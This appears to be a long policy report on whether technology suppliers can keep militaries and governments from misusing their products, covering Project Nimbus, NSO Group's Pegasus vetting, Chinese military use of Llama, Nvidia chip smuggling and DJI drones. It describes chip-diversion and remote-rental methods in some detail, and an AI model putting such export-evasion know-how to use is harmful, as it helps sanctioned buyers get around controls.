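Microsoft could disable the services because its contract with the ministry let it enforce its standard terms. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that right in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract they won in 2021 to provide cloud computing and AI to Israeli government agencies, security services and military units. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes a later investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, describes the terms using leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract.

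According to the leaked documents, Google and Amazon agreed that the Nimbus contract would override their own terms of service. Israel may put any data on the platforms and use any service, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Cloud providers can usually suspend a customer who breaks their terms, but Google and Amazon may not restrict or suspend Israel's access, even if it violates their terms or they later change their policies. If they restrict access anyway, Israel can sue for breach of contract and they face heavy financial penalties.

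These terms resemble the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", except that the relevant law is Israel's. The customer's own parliament can therefore change what the contract allows. If misuse came to light, Google and Amazon would have to choose between continuing the service and breaking the contract.

Israeli officials wanted these terms because they had foreseen a case like Microsoft's. They worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push a supplier to leave, and one document mentions the risk that companies might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage". Microsoft had also competed for Nimbus, but Google and Amazon won, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept the conditions.

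Suppose a company would earn $100 million from a contract it cannot leave, and there is a 10% chance that a scandal will later make it want to leave. If being unable to leave would cost it $200 million in lost customers and staff, the expected cost at signing is $20 million, so the deal still looks profitable and the company might agree to it. This calculation leaves out the people whom the misuse would harm, because they have no part in the negotiation.

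The contract also reportedly requires the companies to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israel's data and keep the order secret. They would signal this by paying the Israeli government a sum based on the telephone code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Former American prosecutors told the Guardian that such signals could violate a court's secrecy order.

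Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations. Google called any suggestion that it was involved in illegal activity false, but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. It said it had been "very clear" about the terms of service and usage policy that govern Nimbus. In an earlier statement, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*, Google said the work was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Amazon told the reporters that it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations and no "visibility into" its customers' workloads. Israel's Finance Ministry denied making companies break the law, but confirmed that both have "stringent contractual obligations" that protect Israel's vital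 interests.

Google's answer is hard to reconcile with the leaked contract. A company can have a usage policy and still have promised not to suspend a customer that breaks it. Before the deal, a Google lawyer warned that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to an email reported by The Intercept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about Nimbus in late 2024. EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) says that Amazon ignored the group's letters and that Google repeatedly promised a reply but never gave a meaningful one.

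If Unit 8200 did move its archive to Amazon under Nimbus, Microsoft's withdrawal led it to a supplier that had already agreed not to withdraw. Amazon's service would then do at least as much harm as Microsoft's (q would be 1 or more), and no supplier would have a contractual right to stop it.

However, a contract cannot physically stop a company from withdrawing service. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, an Israeli scholar of technology policy, says it is an illusion that Nimbus protects Israel from a cut-off, because the project still depends on foreign companies' platforms. Google or Amazon could break the contract and pay the penalties if staying became harmful enough to them. The first term lasts seven years from 2021, so they should also have a chance to ask for a right to suspend service when Israel seeks to extend it, around 2028.

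## NSO Group: vetting government buyers under an export licence

NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, kept the right to suspend its customers' service and built a switch to do so, whereas Google and Amazon gave up the right to suspend Israel's service under Project Nimbus. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) defines spyware as malicious software that gives someone unauthorised remote access to a device for surveillance or extracting data. NSO's best-known product, Pegasus, gives its users this access to smartphones, and its "zero-click" attacks work without the owner opening a link or doing anything else.

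Pegasus is spyware, not an AI model, but NSO's main safeguard was customer screening, and outsiders have documented the results unusually well. NSO sells only to government agencies, vets each one, limits permitted uses by contract, and needs an export licence for every Pegasus sale. About a tenth of its customers in 2021 were military, and the rest were police and intelligence agencies.

### How NSO vets a government

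NSO began formal human rights vetting in April 2020, ten years after its founding, so some of the misuse that researchers have found involves customers it accepted earlier. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes the procedure. Compliance staff first score the buyer's country from 1 to 100, using nine published indices of human rights, corruption and the rule of law. One is the Economist's democracy index, which Helsing also used. The staff then put the proposed sale in a category from A to D, depending on the product, the agency, where it may use the product and for how long.

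The score and the category determine the risk level. A country that scores 65 is low risk for a sale in category A or B and moderate risk in C. A country that scores 30 is moderate risk in A or B and elevated risk in C, but NSO can still sell to it. Category D rules out a sale, and so does a score below 25. NSO raised that minimum from 20 in 2021, and it also keeps a list of 58 countries it will not do business with.

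Staff then look into the buyer's reputation and its country's surveillance law, with help from outside lawyers and investigators in riskier cases. The chief executive, the head of the client business and the general counsel decide whether to pursue the sale. A board committee can veto elevated-risk sales, but in 2023 its five members included the chief executive and the general counsel. Its one independent director had earlier advised NSO on human rights. NSO has disclosed far more about how it vets buyers than Helsing has, but it lets people with a financial interest in a sale approve that sale.

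Under the contract, a customer may use Pegasus only to prevent or investigate terrorism and serious crime. It must get any warrants its own law requires and may not target people for their political opinions. NSO programs limits into each system, such as the number of installations and the countries covered, and the customer can't change them. NSO can also shut down the whole system remotely.

NSO says it can't see in real time whom its customers target. Pegasus keeps a log that operators can't alter, but NSO reads it only during an investigation and with the customer's permission. NSO therefore has to suspect misuse before it can check the log for evidence. A customer that refuses to cooperate with an investigation risks suspension.

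The table compares the figures in the 2023 report with those in NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021). All the figures are the company's own.

| | 2021 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries |
| Countries barred | over 55 | 58 |
| New sales refused over human rights | about 15% in a year | about 10% since 2021 |
| Customers cut off after investigations of misuse | 5 since 2016 | 6 in two years, including suspensions |

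NSO put the revenue it lost from the six customers at $57 million, and the sales it refused made up roughly 35% of the value of the deals it considered. If those figures are right, NSO turned down some of its largest opportunities. But it names no customers, so outsiders can't check which governments it refused or why. Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* criticised the 2021 report for reading "more like a sales brochure" and ignoring remedies for victims. NSO used the second report for lobbying, and in January 2024 one of its lawyers took a copy to a meeting with a congressional staff member.

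NSO also claimed in 2021 that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because most victims never learn that their phones were infected. If 500 of 10,000 uses were abusive, and one victim in ten found out and complained, NSO would receive 50 allegations, or 0.5%, although the true rate of abuse was 5%.

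### What researchers found on the phones

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, first identified Pegasus in 2016, after someone tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In 2021, news organisations and Amnesty International launched the Pegasus Project, the largest investigation of the spyware. Third Way's *What is Spyware and Why Should Policymakers Care?* reports that they worked from a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers and identified potential targets in over 50 countries. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets. Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. This suggests the list had some connection with Pegasus, but a number's presence on it doesn't prove that the phone was attacked.

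Some of the best-documented misuse happened in democracies. Polish prosecutors allege that the government led by the Law and Justice party used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware* (Smalley, 2026). Some of them may have been genuine criminal suspects. But Citizen Lab found that Pegasus ran at least 18 times in late 2019 on the phone of Roman Giertych, the lawyer of the opposition politician Donald Tusk. Poland held a parliamentary election that October. EIU rated Poland a flawed democracy throughout this period, so a seller with a cut-off of 6 would have approved it as a buyer.

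Poland has since made the kind of correction that supporters of selling only to democracies hope for. Voters removed the government in 2023, Tusk became prime minister, and a parliamentary inquiry has led to 11 criminal referrals. Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two former heads of security agencies, both of whom deny wrongdoing. The correction came years after the surveillance, and NSO's screening played no visible part in it.

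Citizen Lab reported in 2022 that the phones of at least 63 people connected to the Catalan independence movement had been targeted or infected. Spain's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 people with a judge's approval. The government has not accepted responsibility for the other cases, and Citizen Lab's evidence against it was strong but circumstantial.

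Amnesty found traces of Pegasus on the phones of several Indian journalists, but India's government denies any unlawful surveillance and has never said whether it bought the spyware. In 2022, a committee appointed by the Supreme Court found malware on five of 29 phones but could not establish that it was Pegasus. The committee said the government had not cooperated.

Forensic work can often show that Pegasus was on a phone, but rarely who put it there. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) describes the first infection that Citizen Lab confirmed in 2026. The victim was a Serbian student activist, and the attack lasted from December 2025 to January 2026. Citizen Lab did not identify the operator. NSO says its spyware is for use against terrorism and crime, and that the company stops any abuse it discovers.

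NSO usually learns of abuse from reports by people outside the company. In 2020 it opened 12 investigations and preliminary reviews, all but one of them after reports from whistleblowers, journalists or campaign groups. Its answers can also be hard to interpret. When Human Rights Watch asked about an attack on one of its staff, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that an existing customer had targeted her number. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that a former customer could have targeted it, or that NSO could have relied on incomplete information, since its investigations depend on customers' cooperation.

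### How much NSO could see

Polish investigators doubt that NSO could see as little as it claims. In October 2026 prosecutors published findings by experts from Poland's Internal Security Agency that NSO had kept exclusive control of the server module that infected phones, and that the Polish agency running Pegasus lacked the passwords for many administrator accounts. The collected data left Poland through servers abroad. NSO also had full access to the system while it installed updates, according to Smalley (2026), in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*.

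The prosecutors said this gave NSO "technical access" to the data but could not say whether it had looked at any particular case. Tusk has since said the company had full access, though he is not a neutral witness because his wife and daughter were among those targeted. The Yeshiva World's *PEGASUS CONTROVERSY* reports that Poland's former anti-corruption chief denies that anyone in Israel had access. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that documents from a lawsuit by WhatsApp support the Polish findings.

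If the prosecutors are right, NSO had the technical means to detect some misuse but, at least officially, did not use them. Using them would have meant a foreign company reading Polish intelligence files, and few governments would knowingly buy a surveillance system on those terms. A log that only an independent auditor could open might be a better compromise. NSO asks some riskier customers to keep records that a mutually agreed third party can review, though even this requires the customer's consent.

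### Israel's export licences

Israel treats Pegasus as defence equipment. NSO needs one licence from the Defence Ministry before it discusses a sale and another before it exports Pegasus, and the buying government must sign a declaration about how it will use the product. The ministry does its own human rights assessment and has refused several of NSO's applications. In principle, people at risk of surveillance were protected by both the company's vetting and the ministry's.

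But the ministry also served Israel's foreign policy. Smalley writes that Israeli officials have long used access to Pegasus as a diplomatic tool, and that they pressed NSO to restart its Saudi contract. NSO had paused the contract after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 and reports linked Pegasus to the case. NSO denies that its technology had anything to do with the murder.

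Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times in 2022 that the Saudi licence had lapsed in 2020 and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had telephoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to get Pegasus back. They wrote that an NSO compliance officer at first refused to switch the system on without a signed licence, but agreed after hearing that the order came from Netanyahu and receiving an email from the ministry. They also found that Mexico and Panama had moved towards Israel's position in United Nations votes after gaining access to Pegasus, though it is difficult to prove that the spyware was the reason.

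Israel also refused requests from some democracies for diplomatic reasons. It reportedly blocked a sale to Ukraine and stopped Estonia from using Pegasus on Russian phones, in both cases to avoid angering Moscow. A vetting procedure based on human rights would probably have ranked Estonia far above Saudi Arabia.

The NSO case is a problem for Palmer Luckey's rule that governments should choose the buyers. Israel's elected government had the authority to decide which buyers to approve, but it was pursuing Israel's interests, and most of the people whose phones were at risk were foreigners. NSO could legally refuse a customer the ministry had approved, but it needed the same ministry's approval for every future sale, so a refusal that offended the government could cost it much more than one contract.

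### The blacklist, the lawsuit and the new owners

The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, which means American companies need a licence to supply it with technology. The Commerce Department said foreign governments had used NSO's tools to target officials, journalists and activists. Later that month, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, dropping Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico, among others.

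The number of countries where NSO reported having customers fell from 40 to 31 between its two reports. The company doesn't explain the fall, and its terminations account for part of it, but the timing suggests that pressure from the United States, Israel's main ally, changed the customer list more than NSO's scoring system had. However, the staff of a blacklisted firm keep their expertise. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, found that the former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, had moved into AI while staying involved in cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues.

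WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019, alleging that the company had tried to infect about 1,400 devices through the messaging service. WhatsApp counted more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among the targets, according to AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for, but an American appeals court rejected this in 2021. In December 2024 a judge found NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded about $168 million in May 2025. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

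The ruling held NSO responsible for attacks that it said its customers had carried out, even though NSO needed Israel's permission for every sale. The injunction protects all WhatsApp users, whichever government wants to spy on them, but it doesn't stop NSO from getting into phones another way.

NSO confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had bought a controlling stake. Press reports said the film producer Robert Simonds led the investors. A month later David Friedman, ambassador to Israel in President Trump's first term, became NSO's executive chairman. The company remains in Israel and under Israeli export control, and is trying to enter the American market.

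In January 2026 NSO published another transparency report and announced "a new phase of accountability". But *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) noted that the report no longer gave the number of customers NSO had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated. NSO may well still vet its customers, but outsiders now know less about the vetting than they did in 2023.

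### Who else sells spyware

A government that NSO turns away can often buy something similar. The *Global Inventory of Commercial Spyware & Digital Forensics* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) collects evidence of which governments bought spyware or digital forensics equipment, which firms sold it and how agencies used it. Digital forensics equipment extracts stored data from a device that the police already hold. The inventory excludes other surveillance tools, such as systems for monitoring networks.

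The inventory by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a research institute in Washington, covers at least 74 governments that bought from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies. V-Dem classified roughly 90 countries as autocracies and 90 as democracies in 2022, so about half of the autocracies and a third of the democracies appear in the inventory. A rule of selling only to democracies would still have allowed sales to 30 of the recorded buyers, including Poland and Spain.

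The inventory probably misses secret purchases. It also counts a police force that buys a kit for unlocking seized phones the same as an intelligence agency that buys a zero-click attack, so it overstates how many governments have anything like Pegasus. It can't show what a particular government did after NSO refused it or cut it off.

Firms based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74 governments. Israel could therefore restrict the market much more than NSO could alone, although some of these firms operate from other countries and don't need Israeli licences. The Atlantic Council's study of the industry, Messieh (2024), *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, maps 435 entities in 42 countries. Only 49 of them are spyware vendors, and the rest are mostly investors, individuals and related companies.

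Governments can also use their own spyware. In the Serbian case, Amnesty found a new version of a different program, NoviSpy, on two devices and concluded that the Serbian authorities had probably installed it while detaining the owners. This method is cruder than a zero-click attack because it requires physical access to the phone, but it lets police who can detain a student read the student's messages without NSO.

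### Why screening should be harder for AI models

NSO could screen its customers more easily than an AI developer can, because Pegasus has one purpose. NSO knew before every sale that the buyer would use it to spy on people through their phones, so it only had to ask whose phones the buyer would target and under what law. An army that buys a general-purpose model may not know what it will use the model for in two years.

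NSO also had few customers. A compliance team of four could study 56 agencies one at a time, whereas the developer of a popular model has to rely on general rules for most of its accounts. Few companies can build a reliable zero-click attack, and Apple and WhatsApp keep closing the security holes these attacks depend on, so a customer that loses NSO's updates soon loses much of what it bought. By contrast, an army can download an open-weight model and keep it indefinitely.

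An AI company that hosts its own model doesn't have to ask the customer for a log, but on a classified network it may see as little of the customer's activity as NSO says it sees. Outsiders are also less likely to help it discover misuse. Pegasus leaves traces on its victims' phones, and Apple warns people it believes have been targeted, which led the Serbian activists to have their phones examined. If an army uses a language model to help select a person for attack, that person has no device that a researcher could check for evidence of the model's use.

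## Llama, Nvidia and DJI: products that reach militaries their makers excluded

NSO Group knew which agencies it had supplied, but Meta, the American chip designer Nvidia and the Chinese drone maker DJI distribute their products so widely that an excluded army can get them without contacting the company. Researchers linked to the Chinese military downloaded Meta's language model Llama for free. Chinese companies barred from buying Nvidia's best AI chips got them through smugglers or rented them abroad. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers flew DJI drones that volunteers had bought from ordinary shops.

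An exclusion can still hinder a military that gets the product anyway. The military may have to pay double, wait a year or settle for an older version, and the size of these losses is the best measure of what the exclusion achieved.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model in July 2023, under terms that prohibited all military use. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built from Llama 2. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, according to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024).

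The researchers further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on military material. They wanted a tool to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* puts the additional training data at 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that a drop in the ocean compared with what developers use to train a large model.

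ChatBIT was modest in other ways too. By the time Reuters reported on it, Meta had released a Llama model about 30 times larger. The researchers said ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Nobody has shown that the Chinese army put it into service.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant when China was investing heavily in AI. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that anyone can modify such a model for new purposes after its release, so Meta's ban on military use is hard to enforce. Meta could in theory sue, but a Chinese military institute has little reason to fear a claim under an American licence.

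Meta had tried screening users before. In February 2023 it offered the weights of the first Llama only to researchers it approved, and someone leaked them online within about a week. Anyone could then copy them without Meta's approval.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that it would let American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, use Llama. It made the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the EU. Meta probably prepared the first announcement before the report appeared, since it already had more than a dozen partners.

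The general ban on military use had lasted about 16 months. It probably restrained the American armed forces more than the Chinese ones, because American contractors such as Lockheed Martin have lawyers who check licences and a reason to comply with them.

The Chinese researchers would have lost little if Meta had never released Llama, because Alibaba released a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, Qwen-14B, in September 2023. According to Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar" because Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate so much.

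### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Two years later, an army that no American company will serve can download a much better model than Llama 2. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

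Raschka used benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* turns such scores into a delay by counting the months between the release of each leading open model and the release of the first closed model with the same score. The gap was almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open model when the page was last updated. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

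These figures may overstate how well the open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. An army's own tasks are more like a private test, so the larger gap is probably a better guide for military buyers.

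If a company refuses to supply an army that can use Kimi instead, the army's model will always be at least three months behind the newest, so the army misses the improvements made in that time. This matters most for finding software flaws, because defenders with the newest model can repair a flaw before an attacker with the older one finds it.

Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, but older models are already dangerous. Epoch's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

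The three-month gap also depends partly on what American companies do. Chinese developers have trained models on answers from closed American models such as Claude. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies are now clamping down on the methods Chinese developers have relied on. If this slows the developers, every army that uses their models will fall further behind. Denying access to a few model developers could therefore set those armies back more than refusing to serve them directly.

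An army also needs hardware to run the models it downloads. ChatBIT's 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters and, at one byte each, needs 13 H100s just to store them. Training a competitor to the best closed models takes tens of thousands of chips, which is why the United States restricts their sale.

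### How restricted chips reach China

The US government, not Nvidia, decided to keep the best chips from China. It imposed the first broad controls in October 2022, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied for permission to sell more there. Nvidia's case is therefore little evidence of how much a company can achieve by choosing its own customers, but it is the best evidence of how well an exclusion works when a powerful government enforces it.

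Since November 2023, companies with a Chinese parent have needed a licence to receive advanced chips even outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The Commerce Department loosened one part of the controls in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington first allowed the sales in December 2025.

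Smugglers usually begin with a purchase that looks legal. A little-known company in South East Asia orders servers and says it will run them locally. After delivery, brokers send the servers on to China, where reselling them is not a crime. In the largest American prosecution, the authorities accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers through one such company. They charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026. Grunewald notes that the reported buyer, a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run the servers, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

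Few courts have ruled on these allegations. The head of Aperia, a Singaporean firm that was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. An American company, Hao Global, made a plea deal in a case where investigators believe 1,776 H100s reached China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful public estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's.

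Epoch reaches this figure by two routes. First it adds up alleged diversions, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts them for false claims, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody detected. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of those in another large case reached China, which reduces the total to about 190,000. If 80% of that is accurate and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true figure is

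190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

A detection rate of 80% would lower the estimate to 190,000, and a rate of only 10% would raise it to about 1.5 million. Nobody knows the actual rate, and Epoch AI based its own guess of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch's second method draws on journalists' interviews with people selling restricted chips in China. It multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips in a year. Epoch then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first. The similar results lend the estimates some support, but they aren't conclusive because both methods depend heavily on press reports.

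CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose method Epoch partly borrowed, had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher total, saying that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is enough power to run very roughly a million H100s.

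Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. Taiwan records the first place it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. The figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling. But units arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

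None of these estimates shows how many chips the Chinese army has. Most of the chips probably went to technology companies. In January 2024 Reuters examined Chinese tender documents and found military bodies and universities buying tiny quantities of Nvidia chips. One army unit in Wuxi wanted three A100s and later one H100. That is far too few to train a leading model but would be enough to run something like ChatBIT, and border controls are unlikely to stop every shipment that small.

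### What a chip seller can check

Nvidia cannot see what customers compute on its chips, but it can check whether they have a building to house them. A seller can also compare an order with the buyer's staff, electricity supply and past business. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, an obscure company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and received them.

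The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office found two employees. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

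Nvidia had commercial reasons to trust a customer as large as Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) says its chief executive also had a personal connection to the company. By that account, Huang resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. It says Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November and that several congressional committees now want to question him. This report has not confirmed the account, and it should be checked against other sources. If it is accurate, the conflict of interest makes Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed less convincing.

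An inspection also shows only where the chips are on the day of the visit. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Epoch still counts the order in its smuggling total.

Software could check a chip's location more often. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional feature to estimate location from how quickly a chip responds to a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. Southern China is more than twice as far away. The method works only if the server can verify the chip's identity and the customer leaves the feature on, and it doesn't show who is using a chip that stays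 in Malaysia.

For licensed H200 sales to China, the US government requires the exporter to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The Chinese importer must also vet its own customers and keep out anyone tied to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). This puts much of the responsibility on a company that Chinese law could force to cooperate with the Chinese army. C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit trade, calls in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) for stronger and more consistent checks on intermediaries and for chip producers themselves to verify who receives their products.

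### Renting the chips instead

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent Nvidia chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Alibaba and others rented them from Megaspeed, which kept the chips in South East Asian data centres. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was Chinese, because BIS had left cloud computing outside its export rules since 2009, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

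Rented access to chips is easier to cut off than smuggled hardware, because the data centre's owner can end the contract. But renting puts another company between the chip maker and the user, and that company makes money by renting to as many customers as possible. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials began studying the practice after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

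The rule of 19 November 2026 on data centres with Chinese customers defines computing power as "significant" above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Operators can't avoid it by splitting work between sites, because the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work as one system. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned, according to Morrison Foerster.

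The threshold would hinder a company training a large model much more than a military laboratory running one. The rule also leaves Chinese firms free to rent from data centres inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's AI computing power by over 60%. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may also build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

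Sellers reacted to the November rule almost immediately. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South East Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Banks paused loans for related data centres. Sellers can evidently do more to stop diversion when they expect to be punished if they don't.

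Chinese developers expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of the company's next models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). This is fairly good evidence because executives don't usually exaggerate bad news on an earnings call, but Lau was making a forecast a day before the rule took effect.

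The earlier controls had already limited how much hardware China could own. King projected that China would own less than 5% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Chinese-made chips haven't filled the gap. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's. He cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei would produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States.

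Yet Moonshot's best model was only three months behind. Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips with smuggling, rented access, copied answers and efficient engineering, so the controls have limited the quality of their models much less than their hardware. The controls may still have stopped them from taking the lead, and they leave these developers less capacity to run models at scale. They also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips. Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic suppliers in the long run, and if they can, American sellers will lose this source of leverage.

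### DJI's suspension of sales in Russia and Ukraine

DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended business in both countries. A spokesman told Reuters that DJI was not taking sides and wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. No law required the suspension. DJI's distributors had also agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned a military use.

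Soldiers wanted the drones because a folding quadcopter with a good camera can find a trench, show gunners where their shells land, or drop a grenade. The popular Mavic 3 cost about $2,200 when DJI launched it in 2021. An army could afford to lose thousands of them, and a civilian could buy one for a relative at the front.

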